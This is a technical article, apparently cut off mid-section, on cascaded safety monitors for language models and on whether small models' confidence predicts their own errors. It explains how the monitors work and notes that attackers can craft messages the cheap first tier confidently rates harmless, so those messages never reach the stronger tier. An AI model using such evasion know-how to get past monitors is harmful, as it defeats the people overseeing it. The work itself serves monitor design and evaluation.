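# Using a weaker model's confidence to decide when stronger oversight is needed

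## How a weaker model's confidence triggers a check by a stronger one

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually also run a monitor, a separate program that checks what users ask (and often what the model answers) and stops exchanges that look dangerous. The main worries are help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Developers also train the model to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. The monitor is meant to stop those exchanges.

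Monitors vary widely in size. The largest and most expensive are capable language models that receive the conversation and instructions for judging it. Guard models are smaller language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Probes are even smaller classifiers that take as input the internal activations of the model already in use, which are numbers that model computes anyway while producing its answer.

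Many developers combine a cheap monitor with an expensive one in a cascade. The cheap model, or first tier, handles every message and escalates some, meaning it passes them to a stronger model, the second tier. The first tier's own score determines which messages are escalated, so the cascade is only as reliable as that score. The people the monitor is meant to stop have the most reason to distort the score.

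### What it costs to check everything

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service. A smaller filter costs less, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report that screening Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku still adds about 25% to computing costs.

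Delay is the other constraint. A guardrail that runs on every request and response has to be fast enough that users don't notice it, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets the target at under 100 milliseconds for nine calls out of ten. Guard models that output only a label can meet that target, but those that write out their reasoning first mostly can't. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 milliseconds per input for Llama Guard 3-8B, which outputs only a label, and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner-8B, which writes a rationale of about 270 tokens (word fragments). In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a label-only guard took 68 milliseconds per verdict and a reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. The two reasoning guards write rationales of about the same length, so most of the gap between 0.8 and 10 seconds presumably comes from hardware and batching.

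The slower model is often the better judge, but not always. On harmful requests, GuardReasoner-8B had an F1 score (a combined measure of how many harmful cases a classifier finds and how many of its alarms are correct) of 81, against 69 for Llama Guard. In the 10-second comparison, however, the label-only guard was both faster and more accurate on responses. Liu and colleagues' system, which reasons in internal states instead of text, scored 83 on requests in 57 milliseconds. For guard models of this size, delay is therefore a weaker reason to use tiers than it was. Cost is still a reason whenever the second tier is a large general model.

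### One message through two tiers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a well-known computer worm spread. As the chatbot processes the question, a probe converts the chatbot's activations into a harm score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the escalation threshold at 0.10, so the system holds the reply and sends the conversation to a stronger second-tier model. That model reviews the whole exchange, classifies the question as historical, and releases the reply after a short delay. Another user's message scores 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the reply goes out immediately and no other part of the monitor examines it.

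The score can also come from a model's output instead of a probe. For a guard model, it can be the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as its answer, which is called a token-probability confidence. A general language model can write its confidence as a number, which is called a stated confidence. When there are only two possible verdicts, the harm score also determines the confidence, so a harm score of 0.04 means a benign verdict with 96% confidence.

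Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of the arrangement as

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f \cdot c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running each tier on one message and $f$ is the share of harmless messages that go up. (Harmful ones are too rare to affect the bill.) They put a probe at roughly 0.1% of the cost of the model it guards, as an illustrative figure. With a second tier as expensive as the guarded model and one message in ten escalated, monitoring then adds about 10% to the bill instead of 100%. The extra delay also falls only on that tenth.

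*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic whose first tier cost about a third as much per message as its second, with around 10% of traffic sent to the second. If a second-tier check costs 1, the formula gives an average cost per message of 0.33 for the first tier and 0.10 for the second, so the first tier accounted for some 77% of the total. Saving more money therefore requires making the first tier cheaper, but no other part of the system catches what the first tier misses.

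### Escalating doubt and escalating suspicion

In a cascade, passing "uncertain" messages to the stronger model is a different rule from passing "suspicious" ones, though writers often use the two words interchangeably when describing cascades.

Under the first rule, the system escalates when the first tier is unsure. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), for example, a message goes on to a stage that uses more compute only if its harm score lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. The earlier stage decides the rest, which it scores as clearly harmless or clearly harmful. Under the second rule, the system escalates whenever the harm score exceeds a threshold, usually a low one. Both Anthropic cascades use this second rule.

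Suppose the first tier gives three messages suspicion scores of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.98. If it escalates only scores in an unsure band from 0.3 to 0.7, it releases the first two messages and blocks the third on its own. If it instead escalates every score above a suspicion threshold of 0.10, the stronger model checks the second and third. This threshold can be low because escalating a message doesn't refuse it. A false alarm then uses some extra computing time, and the user may never notice. With the unsure band, a confident false alarm blocks a legitimate request without a second opinion.

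The two are closer relatives than they look. Kramár and colleagues use separate lower and upper thresholds, and if the upper one moves to the top of the scale, the unsure rule turns into the suspicion rule. "Unsure" can also mean unsure relative to other messages. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did not trust their probe's 0.5 to mark the point of real doubt, so they passed up the messages whose scores fell nearest the median. Their test sets were half high-stakes conversations and half low-stakes ones, which puts the median somewhere near the border. In live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the median message would be an ordinary harmless one, and the rule would need changing. (How to set such rules properly is a subject of its own.)

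Under both rules, the message that scored 0.02 never reaches the second tier. If it was harmful, the weak model has confidently missed it, and no improvement to the second tier will catch it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues identify this as a particular weakness of multi-stage classifiers, because an attacker who can make the weak model confidently classify a prompt as harmless also evades the strong model.

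### Calibration is not discrimination

Whether a confidence score is a good basis for escalation depends on two easily confused properties, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that verdicts given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right verdicts tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

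The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ verdicts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers define "positive" differently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which is relevant if the system escalates cases where the weaker model is unsure. Papers on safety classifiers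 mostly measure how well scores separate harmful inputs from benign ones, which is relevant if the system escalates inputs that the weaker model rates as likely to be harmful.

A confidence score can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for finding errors. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) gives the example of a flat profile, in which every verdict gets a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. The table compares a monitor with this profile to two others. Each monitor has given 1,000 verdicts, 900 of them correct, and can escalate the 100 it is least confident about, with ties broken at random.

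| Monitor | Confidence it gives | ECE | AUROC, right against wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts among the 100 escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every verdict | 0 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| B | 97.5% on 800 verdicts (780 right), 60% on 200 (120 right) | 0 | 0.83 | about 40 |
| C | 80% on the 900 right verdicts, 70% on the 100 wrong ones | 0.25 | 1.00 | 100 |

Escalating on Monitor A's confidence is the same as escalating at random, even though Monitor A is perfectly calibrated. Monitor C is badly calibrated, but it would make an ideal first tier with the threshold set between 70% and 80%.

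*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) overstates the role of calibration when it makes a cascade's viability depend entirely on how well the weaker model is calibrated. Calibration is useful because it lets an operator choose a threshold in advance and know roughly what error rate will follow. But rescaling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) works through a similar toy example and concludes that rescaling will "merely change the value of the rejection threshold".

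ECE's second defect, which bears directly on confident misses, is that it counts a gap of five percentage points the same at every confidence level. At 55% confidence, the gap means an error rate of 50% instead of the implied 45%. At 95%, it means 10% instead of 5%, which is twice as many errors as implied, in the range where a cascade doesn't consult the stronger model. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts at extreme confidence can leave ECE below $1/N$ while the overconfidence, by their own measure, grows without limit.

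AUROC can also make a monitor look better than it is in use, because it averages over every possible threshold and a deployed monitor uses only one. Performance at a single threshold is measured by the true positive rate, or recall (the share of harmful messages that score above it), and the false positive rate (the share of benign messages that do). McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 for separating high-stakes from low-stakes conversations on their development data, but it found only 43% of the high-stakes cases when limited to a 1% false positive rate. That recall would be poor for a monitor working alone. As a first tier, the probe could run at a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, where it found far more high-stakes cases, but the second tier would have to check every extra false positive.

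Coverage and risk are another way to describe this trade-off. Coverage is the share of inputs the weaker model decides alone, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. Risk at a given coverage falls when the model's confidence scores more reliably rank its correct verdicts above its wrong ones.

### The first tier sets the ceiling

Consider 10,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful. The first tier passes up 1,000 of them, including 45 of the harmful ones, and the second tier catches 36 of those 45. The first tier's true positive rate is 45/50, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 955/9,950, a little under 10%. The second tier catches 80% of the harmful messages that reach it. The system as a whole catches 36 of 50:

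$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

If attackers learn to word harmful messages so that the first tier sends only 15 of them (30%) to the second, system recall falls. At its previous 80% catch rate, the second tier would catch 12, reducing recall from 72% to 24%. Even a perfect second tier would raise recall only to 30%. Messages worded to get past the first tier might be easier or harder than average for the second, so the 80% could change, but recall still could not exceed 30%.

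An operator looking at coverage and risk might not notice the attack. Before it, the first tier decided 9,000 messages alone and was wrong on 5 of them, a risk of 0.06%. After it, the first tier decides 9,030 alone and is wrong on 35, a risk still below 0.4%. Harmful messages are so rare that a monitor can miss most of them and still have a low error rate. The operator therefore needs to measure recall on harmful messages separately, using examples whose labels somebody has checked.

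Multiplying the two tiers' recall gives the system's overall recall only if the second tier is measured on the messages the first tier passes up. Published figures often don't meet this condition. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported 96.0% recall for a first tier that picks out biology-related content and 83.8% for the reasoning model behind it. The first figure comes from a sample resembling ordinary traffic, and the second from deliberately difficult cases, including some that had fooled an earlier version, so multiplying them doesn't give the recall for any real stream of messages. For the GPT-5.6 models in 2026, OpenAI instead reported end-to-end figures of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

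### Misleading questions, static attacks and adaptive attacks

The drop from 90% to 30% was an assumption. Finding out how large a drop real attackers can cause in the first tier requires the right kind of evidence, and three different kinds of hard input are often all called "adversarial".

Some test questions are written to tempt a model into a plausible wrong answer, for example by including a false premise. Results on these questions show whether the model's confidence drops when it is confused. But nobody has searched for wording that keeps its confidence high, so a good result is little evidence that confidence would also drop when someone does.

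Static attacks are adversarial inputs collected beforehand, such as published jailbreaks or prompts that once worked on another system. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their cascades partly on 2,500 inputs from people who had attacked different models without knowing that the probes existed. On these inputs, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, because the two tiers made different mistakes and a lenient first tier screened out more would-be false alarms than real hits. They warn that this advantage may disappear if attackers can find inputs that reliably fail to trigger the first tier.

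Adaptive attacks are inputs that someone develops against the system under test, trying again after each failure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to attack their cascades this way. This testing is slow and expensive, and its results quickly become outdated as attackers and defenders change their methods, but no other kind of test measures the threat a deployed monitor faces.

A monitor's results on known jailbreaks can be a poor guide to its results on new ones. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe missed 2.4% of cyberattack requests disguised with known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a far more expensive monitor, missed 8.7%. On disguised requests that another model had newly written, the probe missed 42.5%, about twice Flash's 20.7%. These new prompts were single attempts written without feedback from the monitor, so they don't test a fully adaptive attack.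 The comparison also used the probe alone, with a threshold chosen mainly to avoid false alarms. A cascade with a lower threshold would escalate some of the requests the probe missed, and how many depends on how far below the original threshold they scored.

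## How well small models' confidence predicts their own errors

Escalating when a small model is unsure is only useful if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong. Most of the evidence on whether small models do this comes from exam and trivia questions, because those have answer keys. Most of the models tested are general-purpose, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count roughly indicates its running cost). On these tests, the confidence number that a small model writes is often nearly useless for finding its errors. Other signals work better, but they need extra computing or access to the model's internals.

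### Four signals and what they cost

An operator can get a confidence score for a model's answer in four main ways.

| Signal | How to get it | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number | Text output only | A few tokens, or one short follow-up call |
| Token probability | Take the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer | The model's output scores | Almost none |
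| Agreement among samples | Ask the same question several times and count matching answers | Text output only | One full answer per sample |
| Internal activations | Train a probe to predict whether the answer will be right | The model's internals, plus training questions with known answers | Almost none after training |

For an answer of several tokens, the usual token-probability score is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long:

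$$\text{token confidence} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71, the geometric mean of the three. In a variant called a self-check, the operator makes one more call to ask the model whether its answer is true, and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score.

Unlike the monitoring probes described earlier, the probes in the last row predict whether the model's own answer is right.

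Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, compared eight versions of these signals for deciding when to escalate hard questions to a stronger model. They used eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 14 sets of questions. Two kinds of probe and a score equivalent to the geometric mean above performed best. Both versions of stated confidence matched correctness poorly throughout, so a system that relied on them would escalate many questions the small model had already answered correctly. Later results are mostly consistent with this finding about stated confidence in small models, but they are more mixed for token probability.

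### Stated confidence stays high whatever the accuracy

Asking models to state their confidence as a number looked promising at first. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on factual questions. Training these chat models on human feedback can leave their token probabilities badly calibrated, and their stated confidence was often better calibrated. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.14 for its answer probabilities. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.02 and 0.08.

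However, many of these models didn't expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with probabilities they estimated by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Results for the one open model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, were also mixed. Stated confidence cut the model's ECE on trivia from 0.15 to 0.07, but was worse at picking out a reliable subset of answers. Averaged over all cut-offs, the answers it ranked highest were 79% accurate, against 87% for sampling.

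Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, ran a similar test on eleven much smaller models. Each model had to write the letter of its answer and a whole-number confidence. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA data always listed the right answer first, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Without the shuffle, a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%.

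The study collected 25,168 predictions. The table covers the 1,271 ARC and 617 TruthfulQA questions that Shen did not set aside for recalibration. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
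| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
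| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Below 2 billion parameters, AUROC runs from 0.48 to 0.53, which is about chance. The best result at any size is 0.66. Calibration, measured by ECE, improves steeply with size, but this is because larger models are more accurate, which brings their accuracy closer to their stated confidence. Median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests.

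Gemma3-12B is the clearest case of a model with fairly good calibration whose confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It got 89.2% of the ARC questions right and had an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. It made about 137 errors, and escalating the 10% of its answers with the lowest confidence would presumably have caught about 14 of them, as many as escalating a random 10%.

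Stated confidence also barely changes when questions get harder. Gemma3-4B's accuracy was 31 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, and its ECE was 32 points higher. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 95% on both tests. Similarly, Chuang and colleagues found that the spread of confidence scores across their 14 question sets depended more on the model and the signal than on the questions. An operator can therefore predict fairly well how many new inputs a threshold will escalate, but not how many errors will get past it.

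Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test with a reworded prompt on three of the models. Median confidence was still 0.90 to 0.95, and AUROC came out between 0.54 and 0.58, where the original prompt had given 0.49 to 0.63. Shen concludes that the overconfidence belongs to the models and not to one prompt. Three models and one extra wording are thin support for that, but they at least rule out a single unlucky phrase. (Shen also proves limits on what rescaling these numbers can achieve, which belong with recalibration.)

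Small models sometimes give no readable confidence. Llama3.2-1B followed the requested format only 28% of the time, and Shen could recover a confidence from 72% of its replies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable confidence on a sentiment task under one wording of the question, though it usually did under others. A cascade needs a rule for these cases, and the safe one is to escalate them.

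Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the version of Apple's on-device language model that is open to outside developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. On about 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. Its AUROC was 0.47, which means wrong answers tended to get slightly higher confidence than right ones. About 68% of all its answers were both wrong and given a confidence of at least 80.

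The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently made up answers to 69% of them. It declined fewer than 1% of 150 comparable questions that did have answers, so it was not cautious in general. Three similar models did much better on the false-premise questions, confidently making up answers to 26% (Gemma-3-4B), 13% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 7% (Ministral-3B). Yet their AUROCs on the factual questions were only 0.47 to 0.52. Doing better on false-premise questions evidently doesn't make a model's confidence any better at predicting its ordinary errors.

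Pandey and colleagues then looked for other signs of error in the text. A classifier using 15 visible features, including length and hedging words, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. The researchers didn't record which build of the model they tested, and Apple may have changed it since.

Stated confidence is also coarse. Shen's models used about 20 different values on average. If a monitor writes 95 for nearly every verdict, the operator can't pick out the least certain tenth except at random. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written, instead of only the digits it wrote. With Qwen3-32B on four datasets, this removed most of the clustering but raised AUROC by only 0.009. The method makes an escalation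 rate easier to set but doesn't find many more errors. It also needs the model's output scores, and the main advantage of asking for a number is that it doesn't require them.

### Token probability depends on the prompt

Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer, though it looks like a more direct measure of confidence because it comes from the same computation that produced the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the size of this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and computed the answer's probability in different prompts.

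When the answer's token probability was measured after the question alone, its average AUROC was 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When it was measured after the prompt that had produced the answer, its AUROC rose to 0.757, making it the better signal. The average token probability also rose, from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen for one prompt would be meaningless for the other. Most of the change came from the wording of the instructions, so papers may disagree about which signal is better only because they used different prompts.

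A monitor's scores and threshold should both come from the exact prompt it will run with. The choice of prompt matters less when the model picks from fixed labels, as most monitors do. When Kim and Kang had the models choose a letter from a list, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was ahead.

Kim and Kang's 0.702 for stated confidence is much higher than Shen's results for models of similar size, none of which exceeded 0.58. Kim and Kang's models mostly wrote free answers, where a guess is rarely right. On a four-option test, about a quarter of guesses are right, so a right answer is a less reliable sign that the model knew it. This probably explains part of the difference, though the prompts and questions also differed.

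Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the calibration of token probability and stated confidence on identical questions, using five models with 3 to 7.6 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, stated confidence was worse calibrated for every model. Llama-3.2-3B got 23% of the questions right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.085 for token probability and 0.625 for stated confidence. On easier tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. Those tasks are closer to a monitor's, but the comparison covered only calibration, so it doesn't show which signal finds more errors.

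They also found that people use "the probability of the label" for two different quantities. One is the raw probability that the model's next token is the label. The other divides that by the total probability of all valid labels, which for a monitor would be

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}.$$

Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, with the rest spread over words that aren't labels. The raw score for "unsafe" is 6%, which is below an escalation threshold of 10%. The normalized score, which divides by the total probability of the two labels, is 75%. Switching between the two definitions changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average in the tests. The largest change was from 0.891 to 0.066, for Mistral-7B on film reviews.

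The self-check works unevenly across models and tasks. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the self-check cut ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.134 to between 0.064 and 0.080 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but only from 0.383 to between 0.320 and 0.339 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Chuang and colleagues found that it tracked Phi-3.5-mini's correctness well on arithmetic problems but failed to do so on common-sense questions. An operator would have to test it on their own task before trusting it.

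### Agreement among samples works better but costs more

Pandey and colleagues compared several signals on Apple's model, with each AUROC measuring how well the signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Trivia questions | Grade-school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

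Agreement between samples was clearly the best signal on both, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The paper also builds a remedy around it, in which the system withholds answers that the samples don't agree on. On maths problems, response length did surprisingly well for a signal that requires no extra computation, probably because the model writes more when a problem is harder.

The advantage of sampling is not always this large. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the following AUROCs for the same signals on MMLU-Pro with the Qwen3 family, using ten extra samples per question:

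| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.2% | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.817 |

Agreement predicts errors best at every size, but at 8 billion parameters it scores only 0.022 higher than stated confidence. The much larger gap in Apple's model is due in large part to how poorly its stated confidence predicted errors. The token-probability column covers the whole response, including a short explanation, whereas a monitor would use the probability of the answer letter alone.

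These results also show that stated confidence can partly predict errors in some small models. Tao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.678 for Gemma3-12B, which scored 0.509 on ARC and 0.640 on TruthfulQA in Shen's test. Its AUROC was higher on the tests where it made more mistakes. Questions on a hard test may vary more in difficulty, giving confidence more to track, but Tao and colleagues also had the model explain its reasoning before answering, so the cause isn't clear. They also excluded replies in the wrong format, about 17% on average and up to 5,000 of 12,032 for the smallest Qwen3 model, which may make the weakest models' results look better than they should.

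Longer reasoning also helps. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-4B produced confidence scores about as useful as those of much larger models such as GPT-4.1. But reasoning adds delay, so a monitor can rarely use it on every message.

Tao and colleagues got the best overall results from another signal, in which a second model reads the answer and rates how much it hedges. They used Llama 4 Maverick as the second model, which is far larger than any plausible first-tier model. A cascade that called it on every answer would lose the savings that justify having tiers.

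Repeated sampling is mostly wasted on a monitor that outputs a single label. If the model assigns a probability of 80% to "unsafe", then about 80% of samples will come out "unsafe" under ordinary sampling, and counting them only estimates a number the operator could have read directly. Sampling can add information when the model reasons before giving its verdict, since the reasoning can differ between runs, but each sample then requires a full run. In the Anthropic cascade whose first tier cost a third as much as its second, five runs of a first tier at that price would cost about 1.67 times as much as one check by the stronger model, so it would be cheaper to send every message directly to the stronger model.

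Agreement also has a blind spot. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its samples agree perfectly.

### Activations contain information that stated confidence leaves out

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models' activations contain information about which questions the models will get wrong, so a lack of this information doesn't explain their poor stated confidence. They ran each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. Then they trained a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual share at 0.80.

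A linear probe defines a direction in the model's activation space. The further a question's activations lie along that direction, the higher the accuracy the probe predicts. Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. They compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer.

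The near-zero figure means only that the two directions have about as much in common as any unrelated pair, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Comparing just two directions could also miss a relationship spread over several. Miao and Ungar checked for this by removing the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power. A model's stated confidence therefore depends mostly on something other than the information about whether it will be right.

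This would explain why confidence in Shen's tests stayed flat while accuracy varied so much. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence, adjusting its activations until it wrote a value close to the probe's prediction. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B. For a cascade, it is simpler to escalate based on the probe's prediction, without asking the model to state its confidence.

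The prompt also changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy. When Miao and Ungar asked a model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so high confidence partly went with low accuracy. They attribute this reversal to interference from the reasoning. But they asked for the rating first and took the activations before the model had written any reasoning, so the request alone must have caused the reversal. Their explanation also fits poorly with Tao and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves stated confidence. The effect may be real, but its cause is unclear.

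Probes need training questions with known answers, and they may do worse on inputs unlike those questions. Chuang and colleagues tested this by training probes on 13 question sets and applying them to the fourteenth. The probes still ranked among their three best signals, but all 14 sets contained ordinary questions. Miao and Ungar's probe also predicts how hard a question is for the model, not whether a particular answer is wrong. A well-disguised harmful request may resemble an easy, harmless one, so the probe may rate it as easy.

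### From exam questions to harmful messages

None of the models in these experiments had to judge whether a message was dangerous. The format carries over reasonably well, since a monitor choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" is answering a question with two options. The lessons about prompts, missing numbers and normalization should therefore apply directly, but the error rates and AUROCs may not carry over.

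Suppose a monitor had results like Gemma3-12B's on ARC, catching 89% of harmful messages and wrongly flagging 11% of harmless ones, and was equally confident whether right or wrong. Its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless messages would be about 0.89, because its verdicts are usually right, but its AUROC for finding its own errors would be 0.5. The operator couldn't improve its recall efficiently by lowering the threshold, because among the messages it called safe, those with lower confidence would be no more likely to be harmful than the rest. Escalating on suspicion, like escalating on doubt, needs a score that helps separate harmful from harmless messages below the cut-off.

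Exam results also treat all errors as equal, but a monitor needs to distinguish false alarms from missed harmful messages. Suppose a first-tier monitor makes 95 false alarms and misses 5 harmful messages, and its confidence is lower on every false alarm than on any correct verdict, but higher on every miss than on any correct verdict. Its AUROC for finding errors would be 0.95, yet escalating its doubtful verdicts would never catch a miss. Published error-detection figures rarely separate the two kinds of error, and there is no reason to do so for question answering.

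Monitoring decisions also don't always have one right answer, as science questions do. Whether a chemistry question is legitimate or dangerous depends on the operator's policy, and reasonable people label borderline cases differently. Some of a monitor's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about the label, which no confidence signal can predict well.

Many monitors also check answers that another model wrote. Kim and Kang tested something similar by having their models rate answers. On average, the models gave right answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and gave the right answer less in 22%. This is a poor sign for any first-tier monitor that relies on stated confidence to assess text it didn't write, although checking facts is different from detecting harm.

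The tests with misleading questions are the closest to what a monitor faces. Failing them is a bad sign, though passing is only weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker. Gemma3-4B's confidence apparently stayed at about 95% when the wrong options were only common misconceptions, and Apple's model confidently answered most questions about things that don't exist. There is little reason to expect confidence to fall when an attacker has chosen the words. Guard models might do better, since they are trained for this task and their scores don't depend on the model writing out a number.

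## What recalibration and certified thresholds can guarantee

If only 60% of the answers a small model gives with 95% confidence are right, an operator can treat that 95% as 60%. Recalibration makes this kind of correction using examples whose right answers the operator knows. It can bring confidence into line with accuracy, but it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A certified threshold adds an upper limit on the error rate among the inputs that the first tier decides alone. Both methods assume that future inputs will resemble the examples used to set them up, but attackers have a strong incentive to send inputs that don't.

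### Three ways to rescale confidence

The three common methods take a model's confidence $c$ and return a corrected value $\hat{c}$, leaving the model itself alone. Two of them work with log-odds, which are zero at 50% confidence, positive above it and negative below it:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

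Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(\text{logit}(c)/T\bigr).$$

Any $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. With $T=2$, for example, 95% becomes 81%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) as a simplified form of Platt scaling, and found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and document classifiers.

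Platt scaling, the older method, can also shift every score up or down:

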